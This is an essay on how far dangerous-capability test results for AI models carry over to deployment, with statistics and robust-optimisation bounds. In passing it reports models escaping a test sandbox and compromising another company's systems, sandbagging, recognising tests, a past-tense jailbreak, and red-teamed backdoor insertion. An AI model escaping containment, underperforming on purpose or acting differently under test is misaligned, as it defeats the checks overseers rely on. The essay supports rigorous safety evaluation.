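# How far dangerous-capability test results carry over to deployment, and how to bound the difference

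## What a sandbox result says about deployment, and what it leaves open

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could enable severe harm, such as carrying out a network attack or helping a novice make a biological weapon. AI developers and government institutes run these tests, usually before a model's release, and use the results to decide whether to release it and with what safeguards. Several developers have published safety frameworks that explain how test results inform these decisions. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, a developer using such a framework names in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, and evaluators then test for them.

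Dangerous-capability tests are indirect. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes measuring a system's performance on proxy tasks to find out whether it is approaching, or has passed, a capability threshold that unlocks severe harm. Evaluators can't let an amateur try to build a bioweapon with a model's help, but they can check whether the model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen. This is much safer, but it gives less direct evidence of whether the model could help the amateur build a weapon.

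When a model can act, for instance by writing and running code, evaluators test it in a sandbox, a controlled and monitored environment that limits its power to affect the outside world. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes isolation along three axes. Tooling limits restrict which tools the model has and whether it can execute code, host limits stop it from escaping or compromising the machine it runs on, and network limits control its contact with outside systems, including the internet. Isolation can fail. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had found a way onto the internet and compromised another company's systems, an incident that opens *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Even when isolation holds, it can make a test less realistic, because evaluators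 may remove a tool or connection for safety that a real attacker would supply.

### A simulated network attack

"The Last Ones" is an AISI test that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The network has 4 subnets and roughly 20 hosts, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the intruder already has access when the attack begins.

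AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports results for a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps of the range, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. In May, AISI reported that a later version of the model had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts.

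AISI concluded from the 3 successes that the model could on its own attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems, once someone had given it access to the network. It declined to say whether the model could attack well-defended systems, which is what most readers of the result would like to know.

### From test to claim in four steps

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, breaks a capability evaluation into four steps. Evaluators choose a risk measure, build a proxy task, elicit the model's capabilities on that task, and extrapolate from the result to the risk measure.

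For a network attack, the risk measure might be the chance that one attempt ends in control of a company's network. The Last Ones is the proxy task. Elicitation means prompting, fine-tuning or equipping the model to do as well as it can on the test, and here it includes the tools and the 100 million tokens. Extrapolation means using the result of 3 of 10 on this range to draw a conclusion about companies' real networks.

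Other papers divide the chain at different points. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) also finds four steps in most dangerous-capability evaluations, even where evaluators leave some unstated, but focuses on defining a suite of tasks and using the runs to estimate the probability that the model can solve each one. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) works backwards from the claim that a model lacks capabilities posing unacceptable cyber risk, breaking it into sub-claims that run through risk models, proxy tasks and evaluation settings down to test results. It objects that, in existing practice, the argument connecting these pieces to overall safety usually stays implicit.

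How far a sandbox result carries over to deployment depends on the fourth step, extrapolation, and the choice of proxy determines how much must be extrapolated. The Frontier Model Forum describes "bottleneck" assessments, which test a single skill, such as wet-lab competence, that experts believe stands between a novice and severe harm. A low score is reassuring only if the experts picked the right bottleneck. The Forum also describes "threat simulations", in which novices attempt a core sequence of attack steps, some with the model and some without. These don't require an assumption about bottlenecks, but their designers must trade realism against safety.

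### Notation for the gap

Let e stand for an environment, meaning everything around the model that affects whether it succeeds: the task, the tools, the time and token budget, human help, defenders, safeguards. Let s(e) be the probability that the model succeeds in one attempt in environment e. Evaluators draw their environments from one mix, the test distribution P. Users and attackers put the model into a different mix, the deployment distribution Q. Averaging s(e) over each mix gives a success rate in the tests, s(P), and a success rate in use, s(Q). The transfer gap is the difference:

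transfer gap = s(Q) − s(P)

A positive gap means that the model succeeds more often in use than it did in the tests.

Nobody knows Q before release, and it shifts afterwards as people find better ways of equipping the model. Redwood Research deals with the shifting by treating deployment as a series of intervals with fixed conditions and repeating the evaluation as conditions change. That still leaves Q unknown within each interval. An evaluator can instead declare an environment set U, a collection of deployment distributions that she treats as plausible, and work with the highest success rate the model could have under any member of it:

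worst-case rate = sup of s(Q) over all Q in U

The supremum, written "sup", is the smallest number that s(Q) does not exceed for any distribution Q in the set. If s(Q) equals that number for some Q in the set, the supremum is the maximum.

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) sets up the problem in much the same way. It treats a capability as a property of a whole family of tasks, never of a fixed test set, and its worst-case risk is a supremum over that family. It counts errors where s(e) counts successes, but the structure is the same. It also makes the general point that a model's performance under one distribution gives no principled guarantee about its behaviour under others.

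For The Last Ones, P is close to a single point because every attempt uses the same network and token limit, with no defender. Running ten attempts therefore measures how much the model's results vary by chance in that environment, but not how much they would vary across environments.

### Sampling error and transfer error

Suppose the evaluators see k successes in n trials. The distance between the rate they observed and the rate in deployment splits into two parts:

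s(Q) − k/n = [s(P) − k/n] + [s(Q) − s(P)]

The left-hand bracket is the sampling error from running only n trials. The right-hand bracket is the transfer gap, which is called transfer error when an evaluator ignores it and reports the test rate as the deployment rate.

Sampling error can be large. For 3 successes in 10 independent attempts, the standard exact 95% interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 7% to about 65%. Paying for more runs can reduce this part of the uncertainty. By AISI's figures, a full-length run on its ranges cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so 150 runs would cost less than $13,000.

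Take the case that developers would most like to report, in which the model fails every time. With 0 successes in 150 independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is the value of p at which a clean run of 150 failures would have a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^150 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/150) ≈ 1.98%

The limit is therefore about 2%. With 1,500 failures in a row it falls to about 0.2%, and with 15,000 to about 0.02%. Whether 2% is reassuring depends on how risk is measured. Someone who can make 50 independent attempts, each with a 2% chance of success, has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

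All of these limits apply to s(P), and a hypothetical case shows how little they constrain s(Q). Suppose all 150 trials ran without human help, and the model's true success rate without help is zero. In deployment, one attempt in ten has a skilled operator who steps in when the model gets stuck, and the model succeeds in 40% of those attempts. The deployment rate is 0.1 × 40% = 4%, twice the 2% upper limit. With 1,500 unaided trials, the upper limit would fall to 0.2% and the evaluators would be more confident, but the deployment rate would still be 4%, twenty times the limit.

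*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes the same distinction without algebra. If a system correctly answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity set, evaluators can predict a similar score on other questions from that set. Real tasks do not come from the set, so predicting performance on them requires assuming that the set is a good proxy.

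Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (2026), treat the sampling half rigorously. They observe that current practice readily shows what a model can do but rarely produces sound statistical evidence of what it cannot do. They propose a one-sided hypothesis test, in which the evaluator sets a safety threshold p₀ and assumes that the model's success rate is at least p₀. She may conclude that the rate is below p₀ only if so few successes in n independent trials would be improbable under that assumption. "Absent" therefore means a success rate below p₀, a threshold that someone has to choose.

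The clean run of 150 trials barely passes a threshold of 2%, because a model with a true success rate of 2% would fail all 150 with a probability of 4.8%. It does not pass a threshold of 1%, because a model with a true rate of 1% would produce the same clean run 22% of the time. The evaluator would need 299 failures without a success to pass that threshold. The test also has limited power, which is the chance that it confirms absence when the capability really is rare enough. A model with a true rate of 0.5%, well under the 2% threshold, would get through 150 trials without a success only about 47% of the time.

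Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive exact tests and power curves for such cases, along with corrections for assessing several capabilities at once. They also give a sequential version, in which the evaluator checks the evidence as it accumulates and stops once there is enough. This version needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent. Applying these tools to published evaluations, they find that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities had too little statistical power for the thresholds their policy claims implied. So some claims of absence lack adequate support even before considering transfer. Repairing them would settle what the model does under P.

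### The gap can run either way

The Last Ones differs from a real intrusion in some ways that make success easier and others that make it harder. The simulated network has no active defenders or defensive tooling, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off security alerts, so success is easier than it would be against a well-run company. But the token budget limits how far the model gets. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached 100 million tokens, and AISI expects that a larger budget would have taken it further. A patient attacker with more money, better tools or a human partner might succeed more often than the sandbox rate suggests. Nobody can work out the net effect from the test result alone, so even the sign of the transfer gap is unknown.

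Changes much smaller than adding a defender can alter a test result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats. It also found that the direction of this difference is not the same for safety as for capability, and that the size of the difference can't be inferred from a result in one format.

Writers on evaluation tend to treat results as either an upper or a lower bound on what a model can do. Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as a way to obtain an upper bound on what a model will achieve in a particular deployment. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* holds that evaluations establish lower bounds, because a model that has completed a task can certainly do at least that much. Protective measures must therefore go beyond the demonstrated level by an unknown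 margin.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, build the lower-bound reading into a formal model. They place dangers on a single scale and assume that a system at true level y_t fails every test for a higher level. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level at which any test succeeded, so it can never exceed y_t. The probability that the estimate comes out at or below some lower level a is

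exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from a to y_t,

where r(u) measures how sensitive the tests are at level u. If the evaluator has no tests between a and y_t, then r is zero over that whole stretch, the integral vanishes and the probability is 1. The estimate will stop at a or lower however many easier tests she runs. When evaluators lack hard tests, in other words, their estimate of danger is biased downwards, and the bias grows as models improve.

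The model is useful for that result, but it assumes that sandbox tests never overstate success in deployment. Three successes on The Last Ones prove that Mythos Preview can chain 32 steps in that network, but its success rate could still be zero in a network with a security team watching. A sandbox success gives a lower bound on what an AI system can do in some setting, but not on s(Q), which depends on where people use the system.

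Failures are ambiguous too. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested could not complete "Cooling Tower", a range built around operational technology, the computer systems that run industrial equipment. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the range's ordinary office network. The newer checkpoint solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

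### The "evaluation gap"

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by over 100 experts with an advisory panel of government nominees, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the broader problem that performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. Its evidence suggests that tests mostly overstate usefulness. Systems do well in controlled settings and worse in practice, partly because developers have trained some models on the test questions and partly because the tests cover a narrow range of tasks. For dangerous capabilities, the report stresses that results depend so heavily on the chosen examples and prompts that evaluators struggle to prove with high confidence that a system lacks a given capability.

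They group the limitations of current testing into three kinds. First, tests can mismeasure a capability. Many benchmarks don't measure the capability they claim to, for example because a model can find the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut, and even a perfect estimate of s(P) is then an estimate of the wrong quantity. Models can also underperform in tests compared with other contexts, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments. In that case the test becomes part of the environment and lowers s(e). Second, benchmark scores do not reliably predict behaviour in real use, which is the transfer gap itself. Third, testers cannot foresee every way in which a model might fail. For example, researchers got past some models' safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. This last limitation is a particular problem for anyone drawing up an environment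 set, because the set can contain only what somebody thought to include.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) still lists closing the gap between benchmark estimates and real-world properties as work to be done. It adds that models' ability to recognise tests has reduced trust in some assessments.

### Four responses

Those who accept that the gap exists disagree about what an evaluator can responsibly claim. Some think she should declare the set of environments and report the worst-case rate that the evidence allows over it. Others would test under conditions more favourable to the model than any it will meet in use, so that the sandbox rate exceeds the deployment rate. A third group would rather predict deployment behaviour from records of how people have used earlier models and from live trials of new ones. The most sceptical view is that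 black-box tests, in which the evaluator sees only a model's inputs and outputs, cannot support a bound at all.

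## First position: declare a set of environments and report the worst case

Any claim about deployment that rests on a sandbox result makes an assumption about environments, even if it is unstated. A developer who reports a 2% success rate in tests and lets readers take it as the rate in use has assumed that the deployment distribution Q equals the test distribution P. If she adds that real attackers might do "a few times better", she has assumed that Q could be some other distributions but not all of them, and nobody can tell which. A critic who replies that sandbox tests are worthless as evidence about the outside world has assumed that Q could be any distribution.

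The first position is that the evaluator should write this assumption down as an environment set U and compute the model's worst-case success rate over U. She can then claim that if the deployment distribution lies in U, the model's success rate is at most the worst-case rate. If a critic points out an environment she left out, she can add it and recompute. Wu and colleagues similarly conclude from their theory of testing that anyone who certifies a capability should state the assumptions about tasks under which the guarantee holds.

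No developer or institute appears to have published a bound of this kind for a frontier model's dangerous capabilities. The mathematics comes mostly from operations research and statistics, where researchers developed it for inventory orders, investment portfolios and classifiers. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative.

### The inner half of robust optimisation

Robust optimisation means choosing the action whose worst outcome, over a declared set of possibilities, is best. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) credits the idea to a 1973 paper by Soyster. The original method considers only the worst event in the set, however unlikely, which can make it too conservative to be useful. The distributional version, which the survey covers, uses a set of probability distributions instead and judges each action by its worst average outcome across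 them. This version is usually traced to Scarf's 1958 newsvendor problem, in which a vendor must decide how much stock to order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Scarf looked for the order that does best against the least favourable demand distribution with that mean and variance.

Written out, the problem is

min over actions x of [ sup over Q in U of the average loss of x under Q ]

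Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in a review also titled *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe two extreme cases. The problem reduces to ordinary optimisation with known probabilities if U contains only the true distribution, and to the older worst-event version if U contains every distribution on the possible events. The developer who quotes her test rate corresponds to the first case and the critic who dismisses it to the second, while a declared set lies somewhere between them.

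An evaluator who measures a finished model has no action to choose, so the minimum over x drops out. This leaves the bracketed term, which Kuhn and colleagues call "nature's subproblem" and which searches the set for the worst distribution. Solving it with success probability in place of loss gives the worst-case rate.

The outer choice matters again when the developer decides on safeguards or terms of release. Let x be one such option and s_x(e) the model's success rate in environment e under it. She can compare the worst-case rates across options, but she would first need to redefine U for each one, because the option may change which environments belong in the set. Identity checks on customers would remove some attackers' environments from U, while publishing the model's weights would add environments where attackers have removed its refusals by fine-tuning.

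### Four sets around a test rate of 2%

All 150 test attempts failed, which gave a 95% upper limit of about 2% on the success rate in tests, so we use p = 2% as the test rate. A common way to build U is to include every distribution within some distance of P. The worst-case rate then depends on the size of U and how the evaluator measures distance.

It also depends on how the successes are spread over the tested environments. In the worst arrangement, the model always succeeds in some environments, which make up 2% of the tests, and always fails in the rest. A deployment distribution Q could then concentrate on the environments where the model succeeds, and s(Q) is the weight q that Q puts on those environments. The formulas below are exact for this arrangement and are upper limits for any other with the same average success rate.

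Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Success is an event, so within a distance of 0.1 its probability can rise by at most 0.1:

q ≤ p + 0.1 = 12%

De Bock (2026), in *Computing lower expectations with respect to total variation distance and chi-squared divergence*, finds the lowest average over such a set, for work on classifiers. He moves probability from the outcomes with the highest values to the outcome with the lowest until he has moved the whole allowance. The worst case here is the highest average, so ten percentage points move from failure to success.

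*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) splits the move into two operations: removing probability from places where little goes wrong, and adding it where things go worst. An evaluator may prefer to allow only one. If she allows only adding, she declares that up to one attempt in ten could come from anywhere and the rest come from the tested mix. Statisticians call this Huber contamination, and the worst case is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 100% = 11.8%.

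If she allows only deleting, she gets a set that limits the density ratio, meaning how many times more common an environment can be in deployment than in the tests. Suppose that no environment may be more than five times as common. Then

q ≤ 5p = 10%

Each distribution in this set comes from discarding up to 80% of the test distribution's probability and scaling up the rest. The worst case discards 80%, all of it failures, which leaves the most successful fifth of the tests, with a success rate of 2%/20% = 10%. In finance, this tail average is called conditional value at risk.

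The Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P is the average, taken under Q, of the logarithm of the density ratio. With two outcomes, a radius of 0.1 requires

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ 0.1

This has no tidy solution for q, but solving it numerically gives about 10.9%.

The chi-squared divergence squares the difference between the two probabilities of each outcome, divides by the probability under P, and adds up. With two outcomes the sum simplifies to (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)). Setting a limit r on it and solving for q gives

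q ≤ p + sqrt(r p(1 − p))

For r = 1, the worst-case rate is 2% + 14% = 16%. By De Bock's result, the formula holds until r reaches (1 − p)/p, which is 49 here. Beyond that, the worst-case rate is 100%.

The sizes of these sets are not comparable. For example, the distribution with a 16% success rate at the edge of the chi-squared set has a total variation distance from P of 0.14, a largest density ratio of 8, and a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.20, so none of the other three sets contains it. A reader can't judge how demanding "chi-squared radius 1" or "total variation 0.1" is until the evaluator has said which deployments each one includes. The section "Which environments belong in the set" covers how to choose the size.

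An evaluator can sometimes lower the chi-squared figure without shrinking the set. A proposition that Kuhn and colleagues prove about chi-squared divergence implies that

s(Q) ≤ s(P) + sqrt(r × variance of s(e) under P)

The variance here measures how much the model's success rate differs between the tested environments. The 16% figure is based on the largest variance possible with an average success rate of 2%. Suppose the evaluator repeats her runs in each environment and finds a success rate of 4% in half of the environments and zero in the rest. The standard deviation is then 2 percentage points, and the worst-case rate for r = 1 falls from 16% to 4%. One run in each environment would not be enough to show this, because she couldn't tell from a single success whether the model succeeds there always or rarely.

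### When the true test rate is zero

Section 1 also gave upper limits of about 0.2% after 1,500 straight failures and about 0.02% after 15,000. Putting these limits and a true rate of zero into the same four formulas gives the following worst-case rates.

| Environment set | p = 2% | p = 0.2% | p = 0.02% | p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation at most 0.1 | 12% | 10.2% | 10.0% | 10% |
| Density ratio at most 5 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0 |
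| Kullback–Leibler at most 0.1 | 10.9% | 4.6% | 2.6% | 0 |
| Chi-squared at most 1 | 16% | 4.7% | 1.4% | 0 |

If the true test rate is zero, the density-ratio, Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared sets give a worst case of zero at any finite size. They only reweight the tested mix, and no reweighting can produce a success if the model never succeeds anywhere in that mix. Kuhn and colleagues point out that the Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared sets admit only distributions that are absolutely continuous with respect to the reference, so whatever has no chance of occurring under P has no chance under Q. A limit on the density ratio has the same effect, since any multiple of zero is zero. All three sets therefore assume the overlap condition, that whatever can occur in deployment also had some chance of occurring in the tests.

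The hypothetical model described earlier never succeeded in its unaided tests but succeeded 4% of the time in deployment, where one attempt in ten had a skilled operator. An evaluator who declares a chi-squared set would report a worst case of zero even with a radius of a million, because the deployment distribution lies outside the set at every radius. The total variation distance between the test and deployment distributions is exactly 0.1, so a total variation set of radius 0.1 contains the deployment distribution, and the reported worst case of 10% is above the true 4%.

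The 10% is higher than 4% because the evaluator assumes the model might always succeed in the untested tenth of attempts. If she could justify capping its success rate with an operator at 50%, the figure would fall to 5%. She would need evidence about operators to do that, which more unaided runs would not provide. Increasing the number of clean runs from 150 to 15,000 lowers the total variation figure only from 12% to 10%. The figures in the other rows fall much further, but only because the extra runs tell her more about the tested mix. They tell her nothing new about anything outside it.

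Even total variation is safe only in its unrestricted version. Kuhn and colleagues note that most existing work uses a restricted set, which keeps only the distributions that overlap with the reference. An evaluator who borrows a formula from that work would again get a worst case of zero.

The test distribution of The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, is nearly a single point. Density-ratio, Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared sets only reweight environments that were in the test, so here they contain nothing but the test itself. If we treat Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts as an exact rate, the worst case over each of these sets is 30% at any radius. If one attempt in ten could happen in some other environment, where the model might always succeed, the worst case would be 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 100% = 37%.

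A contamination set lets the untested tenth fall anywhere at all, but the worst case stays limited here because a success rate can't exceed 100%. If the evaluator measured money lost, nothing would cap the loss in that tenth, and the worst case could be infinite. Chen and colleagues address this problem by using data to find a bounded region that holds most of the probability. They let the contamination range freely inside that region and bound the contribution from outside separately. Their experiments concern stock orders, house prices and the classification of online comments. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities could use the same method, but the region would come from data on ordinary attempts, and the losses that worry her most would probably fall outside it.

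### How many runs a declared set requires

The evaluator can list the deployments she has in mind instead of drawing a ball around the tests. Her list has m distributions, Q₁ to Q_m, which Wu and colleagues call environments. She wants to estimate all m success rates to within ε, with a probability of at most δ that any estimate is off by more than ε.

These m numbers also cover any mixture of the listed deployments. *Learning Representations that Support Robust Transfer of Predictors* (Xu and Jaakkola, 2021), a paper about training classifiers that carry over to new settings, notes that the worst mixture consists of just the single worst environment. A mixture's success rate is a weighted average of the listed rates, so it can't exceed the largest of them.

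If the listed distributions have nothing in common, the evaluator can't do much better than test each one separately. To prove this, Wu and colleagues construct m environments, each consisting of a single task, and a model whose error rate on each task is slightly above or slightly below one half, as decided by independent coin flips. Finding out which takes on the order of 1/ε² runs, and runs on one task reveal nothing about the next, so the total must be on the order of m/ε² at least. Asking only for the worst rate makes it no cheaper, because any of the tasks might be the worst. A simple protocol that tests each distribution separately needs about

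m log(m/δ)/ε²

runs. The logarithm is the price of getting all m estimates right at once.

The evaluator can save a great deal when the distributions overlap, since a run that could have arisen under several of them is evidence about each. She chooses one common distribution q, draws all her tests from it, and uses every result for every Q_i. The cost then depends on how far the listed distributions lie from q. Wu and colleagues measure this with the chi-squared radius,

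V = min over q of [ max over i of the chi-squared divergence of Q_i from q ]

and prove that about

(1 + V) log(m/δ)/ε²

runs are enough.

This method uses importance weighting. Suppose a configuration has probability 4% under Q₁ but only 1% under q. It turns up in the tests a quarter as often as it would in that deployment, so the evaluator counts each such result four times when estimating s(Q₁). In general, she multiplies the result of test z by Q_i(z)/q(z), and the average of the weighted results equals s(Q_i) in expectation. The estimate can be noisy because a few heavily weighted runs can swing it. The average squared weight is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of Q_i from q. The variance of each weighted result is therefore at most 1 + V for every distribution on the list, which is why 1 + V replaces m in the formula.

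Large weights could still occasionally distort a plain average, so Wu and colleagues divide the runs into blocks, average within each block and take the median of the block averages. The median is inaccurate only if at least half of the block averages are, and this quickly becomes improbable as blocks are added. With enough blocks, the chance of an inaccurate estimate falls below δ/m for each distribution on the list, so the chance that at least one estimate is inaccurate is at most δ.

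For example, suppose q is uniform over a large pool of test configurations, and each deployment is uniform over its own quarter of the pool. The weights are 4 inside the quarter and 0 outside, so the chi-squared divergence is 3. If q is the best available choice, V = 3, and one run in four is useful for any given deployment. If the m deployments instead share no configurations, the best q splits its runs evenly among them. Then 1 + V = m, and the formula gives the same number of runs as testing each deployment separately.

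If we set m = 100, V = 3 and ε = δ = 0.05 and ignore constants, the shared design needs 4 × 7.6/0.0025, or about 12,000 runs, and separate testing needs about 304,000. At AISI's figure of roughly $85 a run, the shared design would cost about $1 million and separate testing about $26 million.

Once the constants are included, the guaranteed saving disappears at these settings, though a sharper analysis would recover some of it when no weight is very large. The published proof uses blocks of 8(1 + V)/ε² runs, or 12,800 here, and an exact binomial calculation shows that 13 blocks are enough, for a total of about 166,000 runs. Under a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality), separate testing requires about 1,660 runs per deployment, which also comes to about 166,000. The saving is clear for longer lists. With 1,000 deployments and the same V, the proof's constants give about 243,000 runs, compared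 with about 2.1 million for separate testing.

An error of five percentage points is also too coarse for a threshold of 2%. Cutting ε to one point takes 25 times as many runs, which brings the shared design to 304,000 by the formula without constants. Bounding a low success rate can take fewer runs, because the theorems also allow for rates near one half, where chance variation is greatest. If the model fails all 377 runs in each of 100 deployments, all 100 success rates are below 2% with 95% confidence. That is 37,700 runs, or about $3.2 million at AISI's price.

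Wu and colleagues also prove nearly matching lower bounds. For a fixed q, the amount of testing required must grow with V as long as no listed distribution puts far more weight than q on very rare configurations. They do not settle whether this holds without that condition. Some dependence on log m is unavoidable even when V is small.

If the environment set is infinite, the evaluator can choose a finite cover, a list of distributions such that every distribution in the set lies within a total variation distance of ε/2 of one on the list. Moving from a distribution to its nearest listed neighbour changes the success rate by at most ε/2, so if she estimates each listed rate to within ε/2, she can estimate the rate for any distribution in the set to within ε. Wu and colleagues work this out for strings of k coin flips with an unknown bias. The flips can represent k yes-or-no features of an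 attempt, such as whether an alarm is on or a tool is installed, each present independently with the same unknown probability. For k = 20 there are about a million configurations and infinitely many deployment distributions, one for each value of the bias. The number of runs needed grows only with the square root of k and is about 16,000 here, ignoring constants. But real attackers don't choose their tools independently, and a set that allowed for arbitrary patterns among the features would need far more runs.

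All of these results require the evaluator to know the set. Wu and colleagues assume full knowledge of the family of tasks and leave partial knowledge for future work. This requirement is demanding because, to compute a weight Q_i(z)/q(z), she needs a numerical probability for each configuration under each deployment. She can calculate q because she wrote the program that generates the tests. For Q_i, she would have to estimate how often attackers bring a human partner or meet an alert security team. The theorems determine how many runs a given set requires, but not what the set should contain. They also concern averages over each distribution. For properties that must hold on every input, the same paper proves an impossibility theorem, which is discussed under the fourth position.

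They do suggest an order of work. In this theory, the evaluator declares the set of deployments before she tests and picks q so that it covers every deployment in the set. The zero-rate problem arose because she fixed her tests first and then chose a set to fit them. If she had included attempts with a skilled operator in the set, she would have had to include such operators in her tests or admit that she could not.

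### The charge of excessive caution

Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of attempts in one environment and 12% in another, and the developer's threshold is 2%. If 95% of deployment attempts happen in the first environment and 5% in the second, the average is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 12% = 1.55%. The model passes on the average but fails on the worst case, which is 12%. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, a thesis on training agents in simulated environments, criticises optimising for the worst outcome in general because it tends to produce overly conservative behaviour.

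Whether the average passes depends on the weights, since it exceeds 2% once the second environment's share is more than one in eleven, or about 9%. An evaluator who thinks the share is 5%, but wouldn't be surprised by 10%, doesn't know whether the model passes. She can express that uncertainty by declaring a set of possible shares. If the set includes every share up to 8%, the worst-case rate is 1.88% and the model passes, but if it includes every share up to 10%, the rate is 2.1% and the model fails. The 12% figure comes from including every share up to 100%. In this example, the choice of set determines how cautious the result is, and an evaluator who has grounds for a narrower range can declare it.

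Often she has no such grounds. Decision theorists distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from ambiguity, where they are not. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown split, a preference Ellsberg made famous in 1961. In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler built a theory of choice around such preferences, in which an agent with a set of possible distributions ranks each action by its lowest expected utility over the set. Kuhn and colleagues treat this theory as a basis for distributionally robust optimisation, and cite evidence of aversion to ambiguity in financial markets and in rhesus macaques. The evidence shows that this aversion is common, but not that a developer ought to share it when she decides on a release.

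Minimax regret is a compromise between the two rules. The regret of an action in a given state of the world is how much worse it does than the best action for that state, and minimax regret picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. Jiang illustrates it with an ice cream vendor who must place a small, medium or large order before knowing the weather. If cold, warm and hot days are equally likely, the medium order has the highest average profit, $400. It also has the best worst case, $200. But minimax regret picks the large order, because it never earns more than $200 less than the best choice, while the medium order earns $250 less than the large order on a hot day.

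Regret compares actions, so it has no meaning for the success rate of a fixed model. It applies to the outer choice, where the rules can lead to completely different choices. The numbers in the following invented example are net benefits to society in arbitrary units.

| Option | Most attackers are weak | Most attackers are strong |
|---|---|---|
| Release openly | 9 | −8 |
| Release with safeguards | 7 | −1 |
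| Withhold | 0 | 0 |

With a 95% chance that attackers are weak, open release has the highest average, 8.15, compared with 6.6 for release with safeguards. The worst-case rule favors withholding the model, because the worst outcome is 0 for withholding and −1 for release with safeguards. Minimax regret favors release with safeguards, which has a largest regret of 2, compared with 8 for open release and 9 for withholding. The charge of excessive caution looks fair here, since withholding gives up 7 units relative to safeguards if attackers are weak, to avoid losing 1 if they aren't.

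The worst-case rule also has a weakness when some state is bad whatever the developer does. Suppose attackers might already have another model that is just as capable, so that every option ends at −20. All three options then have the same worst case, and the rule can't choose between them. Their regrets in that state are all zero, so minimax regret still picks safeguards. Jiang describes the same failure in training, where a program that chooses levels to make an agent do as badly as possible can succeed by choosing unsolvable ones.

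Both the worst-case rule and the average need a declared set so that the evaluator knows which states to examine, but the average also needs weights. A developer who rejects the worst-case rule for her release decision can therefore still use worst-case rates as evidence by calculating one for each option and each part of the set.

The disagreement also shrinks as the possible harm grows. If the losses in the right-hand column were multiplied by 100, strong attackers would cause a loss of 800 under open release and 100 under release with safeguards. Minimax regret would then favour withholding the model, as the worst-case rule does. The average would still favour release with safeguards at a 5% chance of strong attackers, but only by 1.65 units, and at a 7% chance it would favour withholding.

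## Second position: test under conditions harsher than deployment

An evaluator who declares an environment set has to describe future deployments, and some methods of testing over the set also require her to assign them probabilities. On the second position, she can skip most of that work by testing under conditions that favour the model more than any deployment will, which makes the test a harsher check on the claim that the model is safe. She removes the model's refusals, gives it better tools and a larger budget than attackers have, has skilled people help it, and removes the defenders. If the model still fails, it should also fail in deployment, where it has less to work with. The test rate is then an upper bound on the deployment rate for any deployment milder than the test.

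### Stand-ins for the users and the model

Redwood Research has worked this method out in detail. In the test, the evaluator replaces whatever she can't trust with a "bounding adversary" that is at least as dangerous. She replaces both the people who will use the model and the model itself.

In human-bounding elicitation, a red team of testers takes the place of real attackers and tries to get at least as much out of the model as any of them could. Whether it succeeds depends on its labour and skill. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might misuse the model, and its members are probably more skilled. It can't match the whole open-source community, which keeps finding better ways to equip models, but it can read the same publications as a lone attacker.

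In generalisation-bounding elicitation, the evaluator replaces the model with a version that conservatively represents how the original might behave at its worst. Evaluators do this because something in deployment might trigger dangerous behaviour that no test prompt did, or because the model might have held back during the test. In one study of coding models, a red team prompted the models to slip backdoors into programs, and the researchers then conservatively estimated how many backdoors such models might insert in real use.

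### The dominance assumption

Let h be the harsh test environment. The method needs

s(h) ≥ s(e) for every environment e that can occur under some distribution in U

This dominance assumption means that the model does at least as well in the harsh test as anywhere in deployment. Because s(Q) is an average of the s(e), the worst-case rate over U is then at most s(h).

If the assumption holds and the model fails all 150 independent attempts in h, the 2% upper limit on s(h) applies to every deployment in the set, compared with 12% for the total variation set of radius 0.1. The evaluator also doesn't need the overlap condition, provided the model does no better in the environments she left out than in h.

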